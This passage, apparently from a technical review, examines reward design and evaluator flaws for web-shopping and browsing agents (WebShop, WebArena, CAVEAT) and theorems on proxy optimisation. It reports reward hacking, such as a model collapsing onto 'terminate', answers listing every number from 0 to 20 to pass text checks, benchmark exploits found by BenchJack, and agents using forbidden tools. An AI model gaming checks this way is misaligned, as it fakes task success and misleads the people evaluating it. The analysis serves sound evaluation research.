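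This is probably because these models were capable enough that the problem rarely arose. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate WebShop run in which the same 7B model had a success rate of 37% at the start of training. At that rate, only about 2.5% of groups of eight attempts would fail completely if all tasks were equally hard. The BERT agent of 2022 had never learned to shop, so complete failure would probably have been much more common.

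Some groups still fail completely, and *VH-GPO* adds a way to learn from them. A second model, the teacher, takes over from a page the failing agent reached. If the teacher makes a perfect purchase, the method looks for the earliest point from which the agent could have finished alone. The agent then learns to imitate the teacher's actions up to that point and its own successful actions after it. With this addition, the success rate rose to 77.3% for the smaller model and 79.7% for the larger one.

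It is unclear how much of that gain came from the rescues. Training the 7B model on WebShop took 150 updates of 16 tasks each, or 2,400 groups. The method selected 150 failed groups and the teacher rescued 29 of them, but only ten rescues passed every check and were used in training. Those ten examples would have to account for an eight-point gain, and the standard deviations over three runs were 4.7 points without the rescues and 2.9 with them.

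### Penalties for buying too early

A designer can also keep the all-or-nothing reward for the purchase and add small rewards and penalties along the way. *From History to State* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for WebShop with a program that tracks which options the customer requested and which the agent has selected. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped draft the rules, but no language model took part in the scoring.

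| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Perfect purchase | +3.00 |
| Selecting a requested option | +0.15 |
| Completing the requested options and moving on to the purchase | +0.10 |
| Selecting a wrong option | −0.10 |
| Buying before selecting all the requested options | −0.25 |
| Switching back and forth between two actions | −0.10 |
| Opening a product or detail page again | −0.08 |
| Each step | −0.01 |

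The penalty for buying early reverses one of WebShop's incentives by making it better to give up than to buy the wrong version of a product. In the original scoring, an agent that buys the right sneakers without choosing a colour earns 0.75, and an agent that never buys anything earns 0. Under the new rules, the same purchase loses the agent 0.25, while an agent that looks around until the limit of 15 steps loses only 0.15 in step penalties, plus any penalties for going in circles.

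Rewards for intermediate steps can create new loopholes. For example, an agent might be able to click the same option repeatedly and earn another 0.15 each time. The penalties seem to prevent the obvious version, in which the agent switches from the right option to a wrong one and back, because it would earn 0.15 but lose at least 0.22 through penalties and per-step deductions.

Imitation alone gave Qwen3-8B a success rate of 62.2% and a task score of 69.5. Reinforcement learning with only the final reward raised these to 72.2% and 83.1, and the full set of rules, which includes intermediate rewards, raised them to 76.8% and 84.0. The intermediate rewards added 4.6 points of success but less than one point of task score, as one would expect if they mainly helped the agent complete purchases that were already nearly right. However, Xie and colleagues trained with a single random seed, and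 the small spread they report covers only repeated tests of the finished agent.

Writing good rules is also difficult. When another model, GPT-5.4, wrote both the tracker and the rules, success after imitation was almost the same, at 61.2%, but reinforcement learning raised it only to 65.8%. That is below the 72.2% reached with the original tracker and no intermediate rewards. The tracker and the rules changed together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

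A penalty based on unselected options can also lower the score of a good purchase. The Mitchum antiperspirant had "Powder Fresh" in its title and no option buttons to click. If the tracker lists "powder fresh" as a required option, an agent that buys what the customer asked for could lose 0.25.

### Easy points and the "terminate" action

Zhang and colleagues designed their reward to stop a model from collecting easy points. Their model predicts whether a recorded shopper will click something, type and submit text, or terminate the session, for instance by closing the browser. "Terminate" is the easy answer because the model has no further details to predict. For a click, the model also has to name the right element on a page that may have thousands.

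All three action types earn the same 0.3 when the model predicts the type correctly. Clicks and text entries can earn more for their details. If the predicted button name or search text is similar enough to the real one, the model receives a similarity score multiplied by 1,000. (GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so the effect on training is less extreme than that number suggests.)

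The next table compares the full reward with two simpler versions, each used to train a 3-billion-parameter model after imitation training. Exact accuracy requires every detail to be right. The F1 score measures how well the model identifies the three action types and is low if the model ignores some of them.

| Reward | Exact accuracy | Accuracy on action type | F1 on action type |
|---|---|---|---|
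| Full version | 27.7% | 36.4% | 31.3% |
| Without the extra weight for difficult details | 27.8% | 27.2% | 11.7% |
| All-or-nothing reward for the action | 27.0% | 27.5% | 12.1% |

(The exact accuracy in the second row can't really be higher than the accuracy on action type, so one of those figures must be slightly off.)

All three versions have an exact accuracy of about 27%, so the extra weight makes no difference on that measure. A model that always answered "terminate" would score about the same, because the paper's separate accuracies for each action imply that about 27% of the test actions were "terminate". Zhang and colleagues report that the two simpler versions drifted towards "terminate" and rarely attempted the harder actions, which they call a classic case of reward hacking.

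The all-or-nothing reward was not enough to cause the collapse by itself. In a simpler experiment, imitation followed by a reward only for exact matches left the model with a more even mix of actions, though its exact accuracy of 16.6% was no better than after imitation alone. The full reward did not always prevent the collapse either. A model with 0.5 billion parameters trained with it also reached 27.7%, almost entirely by over-predicting "terminate".

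WebShop's point for meeting the price limit creates a milder version of the same incentive, because most purchases earn it easily and it counts as much as a point for an option that the agent has to find and select. Giving more weight to the difficult requirements would weaken this incentive, but the weights would then reflect what is hard for the agent, which may differ from what matters to the customer.

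### How far success has risen

The best WebShop agents of 2022 succeeded on about 30% of instructions. Wang, Xiong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 37% to over 85% on both training and validation tasks. The average number of actions per episode fell from more than seven to around four.

Shorter episodes are therefore not a bad sign in themselves, since the success rate stayed flat when episodes shortened in 2022 but more than doubled here. Four actions are exactly enough to search, open a product, select one option and buy. An agent that shops this way can't read a separate description page or compare a second product, so it relies on its first choice being right.

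Success rates of 75% to 85% can't safely be compared with the 59.6% achieved by WebShop's human experts. The experts searched a store with 1.18 million products, whereas Xie and colleagues describe a version with 1,000 as the standard test for recent agents. In the small store, a single search can return 5% of the catalogue, so the target is much easier to find. There are also fewer unsuitable products whose listings happen to contain the right words, so false positives like the cabinet lights are probably rarer. This makes the success rate more trustworthy within the small store, but a poor guide to how the same agent would behave in a large one.

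## What the shopping score leaves out

An agent could earn the full reward on every WebShop instruction and still buy overpriced or badly made products, because the formula leaves out much of what shoppers care about.

### Qualities outside the formula

The score ignores any saving below the price limit. The sneaker request has a limit of $90, so an $89 pair and a $20 pair with the same features earn the same reward. For the deodorant with a $140 limit, an agent could have paid four times as much for an equivalent product without lowering its score. The customer only asked for a price under the limit, but few people would choose to pay more for an equivalent product.

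Product images have no effect on the reward either. Yao and colleagues gave their agents access to images, but removing the images lowered the task score only from 60.6 to 60.3. They attributed the small drop to instructions and rewards that use only text. They also told their human shoppers not to judge a match by the picture. In their example, a product looks like blue ankle socks in the photo, but it is the wrong choice because the listing's text doesn't confirm this.

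WebShop's product pages have a line for the rating and a button that opens the reviews, but neither ratings nor reviews affect the score. In one purchase record from a dataset on Hugging Face, a fluoride-free toothpaste with no rating earned the full reward. The record has no field for reviews. The toothpaste page also doesn't name the seller or give a delivery date, so an agent would have had no information for choosing a reliable seller.

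How the agent made the purchase doesn't affect the score. An agent that compares five products and one that picks at random get the same reward if they buy the same thing. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that language models trained on the standard WebShop score completed almost no purchases without using tools they had been told not to use. However, the same models had completed none without using such tools before this training either.

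Yao and colleagues describe a different weakness among WebShop's limitations. Some attributes are generic, such as "easy to use", while some options are very specific, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)". An agent may therefore use an unusual option to find the product and ignore the rest of the instruction. The search engine makes this easy because it indexes option text along with titles and descriptions. If only one product has the option, searching for it finds the target, which also meets the other requirements, so the agent earns the full score. The same strategy could fail badly in a shop where many products share the option.

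Yao and colleagues suggest making more use of images and reviews in future tasks. A judge model could also assess some of these qualities, though it would make its own errors.

### When a proxy omits part of what matters

A quality the score leaves out may improve or decline by accident, but the risk of decline is greater when scored and unscored qualities need the same limited money, time or materials. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case mathematically.

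In their model, L attributes describe the state of the world, and people want more of each. A utility function U gives the true value of a state and rises with every attribute. The designer gives the agent a proxy that includes only J of the attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of those. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is a cost function that rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The agent gradually changes the state until the proxy is as high as it can go.

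By Theorem 1, if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state. To see why, suppose an unscored attribute, such as durability, is still above its minimum in the final state. Reducing durability slightly would free resources that the agent could use to improve a scored attribute. This would raise the proxy, so the agent had not reached the highest proxy value.

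This doesn't yet show that the final state is bad. The unscored attribute may hardly matter, or its lowest level may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem, which gives two conditions for harm:

- For any level of utility u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without eventually running out of resources or falling below u.
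- At least one unscored attribute has a sufficiently low lower bound.

Under these conditions, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to u or less, whatever optimisation method the agent uses. Since u can be any number, the loss can be arbitrarily large if the lower bound is low enough.

The first condition tends to hold when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

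(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is roughly how much utility a little more spending on attribute i would buy. They prove that the first condition holds if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, provided that utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and that marginal costs stay above some positive amount. Early trade-offs in favour of the scored attributes may then be worthwhile, but later ones cost more than they bring in.

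The paper's example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. An agent that optimises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

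### A worked example

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness and beauty, and the same numbers work for sneakers. Let x be how well a pair matches the request and y how durable it is. The customer's utility is x + y, but the score depends only on x. Neither attribute can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each extra unit of an attribute doubles what that attribute costs.

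Suppose the agent starts at x = 3 and y = 3, and uses up any spare resources before it sacrifices durability.

| Stage | Match with the request (x) | Durability (y) | True utility (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No spare resources left | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Trading durability for a better match | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Continuing the trade | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Highest possible score | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

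The first improvement in x doesn't reduce y, because the starting state uses only 8 + 8 = 16 of the 20 units. Utility reaches 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64, which requires about 3.32 of each attribute. From then on, every gain in x requires a larger loss in y. At x = 4 and y = 2, putting a small amount of the budget into durability would add four times as much utility as putting the same amount into a better match, but the agent keeps increasing x because the score depends only on x. By the end, the score has risen from 3 to 4.25 and the customer's utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25.

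If the agent starts at x = 2 and y = 2 instead, utility begins at 4, so the same final state is a slight improvement. The agent still goes too far, because on the way it passes through x = 4 and y = 2, where utility is 6.

The loss in utility also depends on the lower bound for durability. Suppose durability could fall to −10, perhaps because the shoes break and injure the wearer. The agent could then raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and utility would drop from 4.25 to −5.68.

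Neth uses the two starting points to criticise the compactness condition. The condition holds in both cases, but only the first ends in a loss. It also excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though optimising a proxy can still do harm when there is such a limit.

Neth proposes a more direct condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some unscored attribute starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with this attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. By Theorem 1, the agent must then end up in a worse state than it started in. The condition holds for the start at (3, 3), because no state with zero durability is worth more than 4.25. It fails for the start at (2, 2). A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible states have some unscored attribute above its minimum. Under this condition, the agent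 must miss the best outcome but does not necessarily cause harm.

### How well a shop fits the model

Shopping involves trade-offs between scored and unscored qualities. At a given price, a manufacturer who pays for a waterproof lining has less to spend on stitching. An agent with a limited number of steps faces a similar choice, since it can't use the same step to find the right option and to read reviews.

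The theorem also requires a proxy that keeps rising as a scored attribute improves, but WebShop's reward is capped at 1. This cap can protect the customer. Suppose the sneakers earn full marks once x reaches 3.5. Starting from (3, 3), the agent can get there without any loss of durability and has no reason to go further. But a more demanding request can remove this protection. If full marks require x = 4.2, durability can be at most 0.7, and even the best such purchase is worth only 4.9.

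A bigger problem is that the proof assumes the agent can trade a little of one attribute for a little of another, while a shopping agent can only choose among products that exist. If the best-matching listing is for a well-made shoe, the agent will buy a well-made shoe, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

The model fits sellers better than it fits agents, because sellers decide how to spend a limited budget. If many customers used agents that chose products by matching attributes, a seller could profit by spending less on materials and more on writing listings, which would be a case of adversarial Goodhart.

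Most bad purchases have a limited cost, so the theorem's unlimited losses probably don't apply to ordinary shopping. Neth's condition could still hold, depending on the starting point. An agent that buys the first search result serves its customers poorly, so even too much training could leave them better off than before, as in the start at (2, 2). A careful shopper who hands the job to an agent has more to lose because they already buy well.

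Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer can avoid the harm by changing the proxy as the state changes. If the proxy always contains the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, and the agent doesn't waste resources, small enough steps raise utility. In the sneaker example, the designer would start scoring durability instead once x was higher than y. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on utility, when the designer used a proxy because these were hard to measure.

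### Every quality scored, with the wrong weights

Adding the missing qualities to the score may not be enough to fix it, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They extend the attributes model to proxies that include everything people care about and rise with each attribute, but trade one attribute off against another at the wrong rate.

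Their theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If attribute values are bounded, then for any level of utility below the maximum, some proxy of this kind leaves people at that level or lower in the limit of strong optimisation exactly when some state on the frontier has utility that low. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Serving as many meals as possible at the lowest level of satisfaction is on the frontier, so some proxy that rewards both still leads there.

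In the sneaker example, the two ends of the frontier are its worst states, each with a utility of 4.25. A proxy that rewards both matching and durability can still lead the agent to the same state as one that ignores durability, but only if its weights are very wrong. With a weighted sum, the agent gives up all durability only if matching has at least 19 times the weight of durability. If the ratio is 4 to 1, the agent stops at x = 4 and y = 2, where utility is 6, less than a tenth below the best possible. Equal weights are exactly right here, but not for a customer who cares more about one quality than the other.

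Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that such proxies exist and do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. In their most extreme result, a proxy that rewards every attribute leads to the worst possible state, but this requires the region of possible states to have a shape they call "not terribly natural".

Another result in the same paper is mildly reassuring for shopping. It concerns a finite set of states, which could stand for products, each with a true value from 0 to 1. If no product is perfect, a score that is wrong about just one product can lead a strong optimiser to choose the worst one. If some products are perfect, and the true values include at least three different levels, the score has to be wrong about all the perfect products and at least one other before the worst outcome is certain. In a store of 1,000 products with ten perfect ones, that means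 at least 11 errors. With fewer errors, the agent may still buy a bad product whose score ties with a good one's, but it isn't certain to.

### When the platform promotes something else

No seller can pay for a better position in WebShop's search results. Real platforms often earn more from some purchases than from others, and they can arrange their pages to favour those purchases. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents still buy the best product for the user under these conditions.

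One benchmark has nine simulated marketplaces, including sites for holiday accommodation, groceries and general retail. Each request combines requirements, such as a price limit, with preferences, such as the lowest price or the longest battery life. Exactly one product in each task meets every requirement and is the best on every preference. The evaluator can therefore check whether the agent ordered that product, without deciding how to weigh the preferences against each other.

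Each of the 52 tasks has two versions with the same request, products and prices. One version has no steering. In the other, the marketplace promotes six products, chosen at random but never including the best one, through eight common practices:

- sponsored positions near the top of the results
- a ranking that favours the promoted products
- prices that leave out necessary costs until later
- discount badges and comparisons with higher prices
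- preselected extras and bundles
- warnings about low stock or high demand
- badges and prominent reviews that suggest a product is trustworthy
- extra steps for choices the platform doesn't favour

The information is all true, and the agent can find everything it needs before it buys.

Five language models attempted each task three times in each version, which gives 780 episodes per version. The table also includes a test with much larger catalogues, in which one model attempted five tasks ten times each.

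| Measure | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Bought the best product, all five models | 78.6% | 17.3% |
| Bought the best product, strongest of the five | 91.0% | 53.8% |
| Bought one of the six promoted products, all five models | 1.3% | 62.8% |
| Bought the best product, large catalogues | 90.0% | 0.0% |

In about three quarters of the episodes where the agent missed the best product under steering, it bought one that the platform promoted.

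The large-catalogue test used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with a high reasoning setting. Each task had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. In all 50 episodes with steering, the agent stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best. All 50 purchases would have been successes under a score based only on the requirements, like WebShop's.

Li and colleagues also calculate a graded score that gives credit for a saving below the price limit. A purchase that fails any requirement gets 0. Otherwise, the score for each preference is the square of the share of the possible improvement that the purchase achieves, and the final score is the average over the preferences. If the limit is 90 dollars, the cheapest suitable sneakers cost 20, and price is the only preference, the scores are:

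| Price | Share of the possible saving | Graded score | WebShop's point for price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $55 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| $89 | 0.014 | 0.0002 | 1 |

Under steering, the average score across the five models fell from 0.835 to 0.263. Purchases other than the best product averaged only about 0.11, so by this measure the agents were not choosing products nearly as good as the best one.

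A single practice was enough to cause many of the failures. On 20 retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol with a low reasoning setting bought the best product every time without steering, 63.3% of the time with only sponsored positions, and 51.7% of the time with all eight practices. In another test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored position. Before the move, the agent opened the product's page in 45 of 60 episodes and never bought it. Afterwards, it opened the page in all 60 and bought the product in 48. The agent usually opened the page even without the sponsored position, so the position must have changed how it judged the product.

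The agents also ranked preferences that users had left unranked. When a request gave two preferences, GPT-5.6 Sol usually favoured the first. In 86 of 100 episodes with large catalogues, it bought the product that was best on that preference among those it had inspected. Cross and colleagues study this kind of error, where the agent considers both qualities but gives them weights that the user never asked for.

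*CAVEAT* tested general-purpose models and trained none of them on an attribute-matching score, so it doesn't show that such training causes these failures. The 17.3% is also not an estimate for real shops, because the test combines all eight practices and always sets the platform's aims against the user's. On the other hand, Li and colleagues left out fake reviews, invented discounts and other deceptive practices that agents may meet on real sites.

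More reasoning helped on the 20 retail tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol's success under steering rose from 51.7% at the low setting to 90.0% at the high one. In the large catalogues, the high setting did not help until Li and colleagues changed the agent's procedure. They had the agent write down the user's requirements and preferences before browsing, and gave it a tool to check, before buying, whether it had searched widely enough and settled the relevant facts. The agent then bought the best product in 80.0% of episodes. Similar advice in the prompt alone raised the figure only to 13.3%.

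## Matching answers and page states in browsing tasks

A browsing task can end with an answer to a question, a particular page on the screen or a change to the site, whereas a shopping task ends with a purchase. WebArena has all three kinds of browsing task, and its evaluator scores each episode either 1 or 0.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum filled with posts from Reddit, a GitLab site for software projects, and the management pages of an online store. Researchers host the sites on their own machines and can reset them to the same starting state. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates with blanks to fill in, so many tasks differ only in a name or a date. Zhou and colleagues wrote the tasks. Two annotators worked out each reference answer, and a third decided when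 they disagreed.

### Five checks

The table shows one WebArena task for each kind of check. The results in the last two columns are invented.

| Check | Task, and what the evaluator looks for | A wrong result that passes | A right result that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Name the customer with the most cancellations: "Samantha Jones" | A lucky guess | "The customer is Samantha Jones" |
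| Required text | Find the name and email that go with a phone number: "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" | "It is not Sean Miller (sean@gmail.com)" | "Miller, Sean: sean@gmail.com" |
| Fuzzy match by a language model | Compare the walking and driving times for a route: 2h58min and 21min | A wrong time that the model overlooks | A correct answer that the model misreads |
| Final URL | Open the code changes waiting for my review: one exact address | The right address, but the page failed to load | The same list at an address with an extra sorting setting |
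| Page content | Ask in the New York forum whether I need a car: an address with "/f/nyc" and a post with "a car in NYC" | "I just sold a car in NYC" | "Do I need a car in New York?" |

Exact match accepts few wrong answers, although an agent can guess correctly when only two or three answers are plausible. It rejects a correct answer written as a full sentence, so Zhou and colleagues mainly use it where answers have a standard format. The released program seems looser than their description. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten agent benchmarks with an automated tool, BenchJack. They found that WebArena's exact match often ignores capitalisation and accepts the reference anywhere in the answer, much like the second check.

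The required-text check passes any answer that contains the reference, or all the references if there are several. A correct answer can therefore be a full sentence, but the check ignores everything else in the answer, so one that denies the reference or contradicts itself also passes. In the route task, an agent that swapped the walking and driving times would still pass because its answer would contain both, so Zhou and colleagues use a language model to judge answers to tasks like this one.

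That model is a 2023 version of GPT-4. It receives the question, the reference and the agent's answer, and labels the answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. Only "correct" earns the point. The model scores 82 of the tasks. In 49 of these the answer is a date or a length of time, so the model only has to recognise equivalent formats, such as "2h58min" and "2:58". It made no mistakes on 1,800 generated examples of this kind. Zhou and colleagues also checked 40 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 39, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 87% to over 99%.

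The URL check suits tasks where the only goal is to reach a particular page. It works badly when several URLs lead to the same content, or when a site changes what it displays without changing the URL.

To check page content, a short program fetches the relevant item, such as the newest post or a database record, and applies one of the two text checks to it. This is better evidence than the agent's own report, because the post has to exist. But the program checks only the places where its author expected a change. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that WebArena's checks cover only the parts of a site that matter to the task. An agent that posts the question and also deletes somebody's old post would probably get full marks.

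These small programs also break when a page changes. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and lowered one agent's measured success on them by 28 percentage points. WebArena avoids this problem by hosting its own copies of websites.

### Tasks with no valid answer

Some WebArena requests are impossible. One asks for the simulated shop's contact number, which the site doesn't list. The agent should reply "N/A", meaning that it can't do the task.

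The success rates that Zhou and colleagues report imply that 36 of the 812 tasks (4.4%) are of this kind. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of WebArena, because the language model accepts an empty reply when the reference is "N/A". In the original tests, the agent based on Google's text-bison model succeeded on only 5.05% of tasks.

The original GPT-4 results show how much this can distort a score. When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it correctly stopped on 28 of the 36 impossible tasks, but it also labelled 54.9% of the feasible ones impossible. It succeeded on 95 tasks (11.7%), so nearly 30% of its successes came from giving up. Without that instruction, it correctly labelled only 16 of the impossible tasks, but its success rate rose to 14.4%.

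An honest "N/A" is valuable to a user and should earn a reward, but the evaluator gives the same reward to an agent that searched the whole shop for a phone number and one that gives up on everything. The difference shows only in their scores on feasible tasks. Impossible requests make up a much larger share of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. On the airline tasks, an agent that does nothing succeeds 38% of the time, while an agent based on GPT-4o managed 35%.

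### Wrong answers that pass

In one WebArena task, the agent must find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard University and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues describe an episode in which the agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8 minutes. The total is 53 minutes, ten fewer than the reference answer, but the language model grading the response marked it as correct.

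The reason is unclear. The agent never stated a total, so the model had to add the two numbers before comparing the sum with the reference, and it may not have done so. A plain text search for "63" would have correctly rejected this answer, but it would also have wrongly rejected "1 hour and 3 minutes".

Zhu and colleagues at one point fault WebArena for using this model without validating it, although their own detailed assessment credits the validation by Zhou and colleagues. Both judgements can be partly right, because the validation mostly tested whether the model could recognise different formats, while the travel-time answer required arithmetic.

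Required-text checks have a more systematic weakness. They test only whether the reference answer is present, and many reference answers are very short, such as a small whole number, "yes" or "no". Suppose a task asks how many orders are still pending, and the true number is between 0 and 20. An agent that lists all 21 numbers will always pass, without opening the orders page. The same list passes every other task whose answer is a number in that range, and adding "yes" and "no" covers tasks with those answers. Wang and colleagues confirmed that a single fixed answer, written with no knowledge of the task, passes many of WebArena's text checks. It wouldn't pass a task that requires a customer's email address, because nobody would include that address by chance.

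A person would reject such an answer, but milder versions are harder to judge. Suppose the agent replies, "12, or 14 if you count the orders on hold." This may be the most helpful answer available, or the agent may have failed to determine which number is right and included both so that one would match. The check gives full marks in both cases if the reference is 12 or 14.

The BenchJack audit also found flaws in the software around WebArena's checks that allow an agent to score without doing the tasks.

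These errors seem to have a modest effect on ordinary agents' average scores. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. The much higher scores in the BenchJack audit came from a tool built to find weaknesses, so they show what is possible under strong optimisation pressure rather than how often ordinary agents benefit.

### Right answers that fail

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 public recordings of episodes that five benchmarks had scored as failures, to check whether the agent had really failed. Two language models labelled every recording. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, including every case where the models disagreed.

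| Benchmark | Failures examined | The agent had succeeded | The task was broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The agent was not at fault in 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Most of the broken tasks were on AssistantBench, where agents use the live web and ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs.

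WebArena had the highest rate of false negatives, at 21.7% (5 of 23). In all five cases, its text matching had rejected a correct answer. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts, out of the top ten in a books forum, that recommended a single book. The sample is small, however, and the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 42%. WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields in business software, had no false negatives in 24 failures. This is encouraging for checks on structured data, although the true rate could still be above 10%.

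The labels are uncertain too. The two groups of people agreed on 85.6% of the 104 recordings they both reviewed. The share of verdicts considered wrong on those recordings ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the labeller. One of the language models identified 14 false negatives when it had the screenshots, but only eight when it had just the text.

An agent's success rate can be much higher than its score suggests if the evaluator marks some successful episodes as failures. If the evaluator accepts 30% of episodes, all of them genuine successes, and 21.7% of the rest were also successes, the agent succeeded about 45% of the time. At the two ends of the interval, the success rate would be 37% or 59%.

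### A review of every failed task

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise estimate for a smaller version of the benchmark. *WebATLAS* (2025), a paper on a web agent that learns from experience, describes WebArena-Lite as a quality-controlled set of 165 tasks. It prefers this set partly because people could complete only 78% of the original tasks, which it takes to mean that many of them are impossible. Zhou and colleagues, however, attribute half of the human failures to people misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the work unfinished, and report that in the other half people went further off course. The 22% failure rate is therefore weak evidence that the tasks were faulty.

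Gan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in four settings. The agent was limited to either 15 or 25 actions. It always had a memory aid that recorded its progress, and in two of the settings it also had written guidance on how to do similar tasks. Reviewers then examined every failed episode using the site's state, the screenshots and the agent's final answer.

| Setting | Successes according to the evaluator | Successes after review | Missed successes |
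|---|---|---|---|
| Memory aid, 15 actions | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| Memory aid and guidance, 15 actions | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| Memory aid, 25 actions | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| Memory aid and guidance, 25 actions | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

Across the four settings, the evaluator missed 47 successes, which lowered the measured success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points in each. These were about 10% of the 468 runs it marked as failures, at the bottom of the range consistent with Dong and colleagues' WebArena sample. WebArena-Lite's quality control may have removed some of the worst checks.

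The reviewers changed a failure to a success only on firm evidence. They accepted an equivalent answer in another format, harmless extra text, a list in a different order when the task didn't specify one, or a successful change that the final check had missed. They didn't accept the agent's claim that it had finished. In one episode, the agent entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran it, so the reviewers left the score at zero.

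The missed successes also affected comparisons between settings. According to the evaluator, giving the agent with only a memory aid 25 actions instead of 15 lowered its successes from 49 to 43. After review, the numbers were 58 and 57. A developer who relied on the automatic score might have concluded that the longer limit did harm, when most of the apparent decline came from the evaluator. (With one attempt per task in each setting, a difference of six could also be chance.)

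Gan and colleagues reviewed only the failures, so their corrections could only raise the success rate. If a tenth of the 51 episodes that the evaluator accepted in the last setting were false positives, the true number of successes would be about 58, not 63. Dong and colleagues also sampled only failures. Neither study shows whether WebArena understates or overstates performance on balance, because that depends on false positives as well as false negatives.

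### What the errors do in training

False positives and false negatives can partly cancel out when scores are averaged, but in training they occur in different episodes and the agent learns different things from them.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the question about pending orders. In one, it reads through the orders but miscounts by one. In two, it gives up. In the fourth, it lists every number from 0 to 20. A required-text check rewards only the list, so training with GRPO makes the agent more likely to list numbers. The attempt that miscounted gets the same reward as the two that gave up, even though it was nearly right.

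The agent may also keep listing many numbers after it has learned to find the right one. The check ignores extra text, so adding twenty wrong numbers doesn't lower the score. Once every attempt passes, training no longer pushes the agent to stop.

But training can reinforce only what the agent sometimes does. A language model rarely answers a simple question with a long list of numbers, so training may never get a chance to reward this. Wang and colleagues constructed their answer deliberately, so their result doesn't show that an agent trained on WebArena would learn to produce it. Models do often give two possible answers when they are unsure, so training seems more likely to gradually increase this kind of hedging.

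A false negative instead penalises a correct answer. For example, four attempts at the travel-time task might be scored by an exact-match check for "63 minutes". Two answer "63 minutes", one answers "1 hour and 3 minutes", and one answers "53 minutes". The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The third answer is correct but gets the same penalty as the wrong one. Training therefore favours the evaluator's wording as well as the right duration.

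This may do little harm if the accepted wording is easy to learn. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the model abandoned a format that the checker rejected. The accepted wording is harder to learn in WebArena because its reference answers don't all follow one style. One task may require an exact match to a bare name, while another may accept a whole paragraph as long as it contains the required text, and the request doesn't indicate which check applies. An agent trained on both kinds of task might learn to copy short phrases from the page, since the reference often has the same wording. That would usually suit the user, but not when the question calls for an explanation.

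If the evaluator rejects a valid way of changing a site, the agent can't fix this by rewording its answer and has to learn the particular route or result that the check accepts. All eight OSWorld false negatives in the audit by Dong and colleagues were valid alternatives of this kind. A judge model could recognise more of them, but it could also make errors like the one in the travel-time task.

### Repairing the checks

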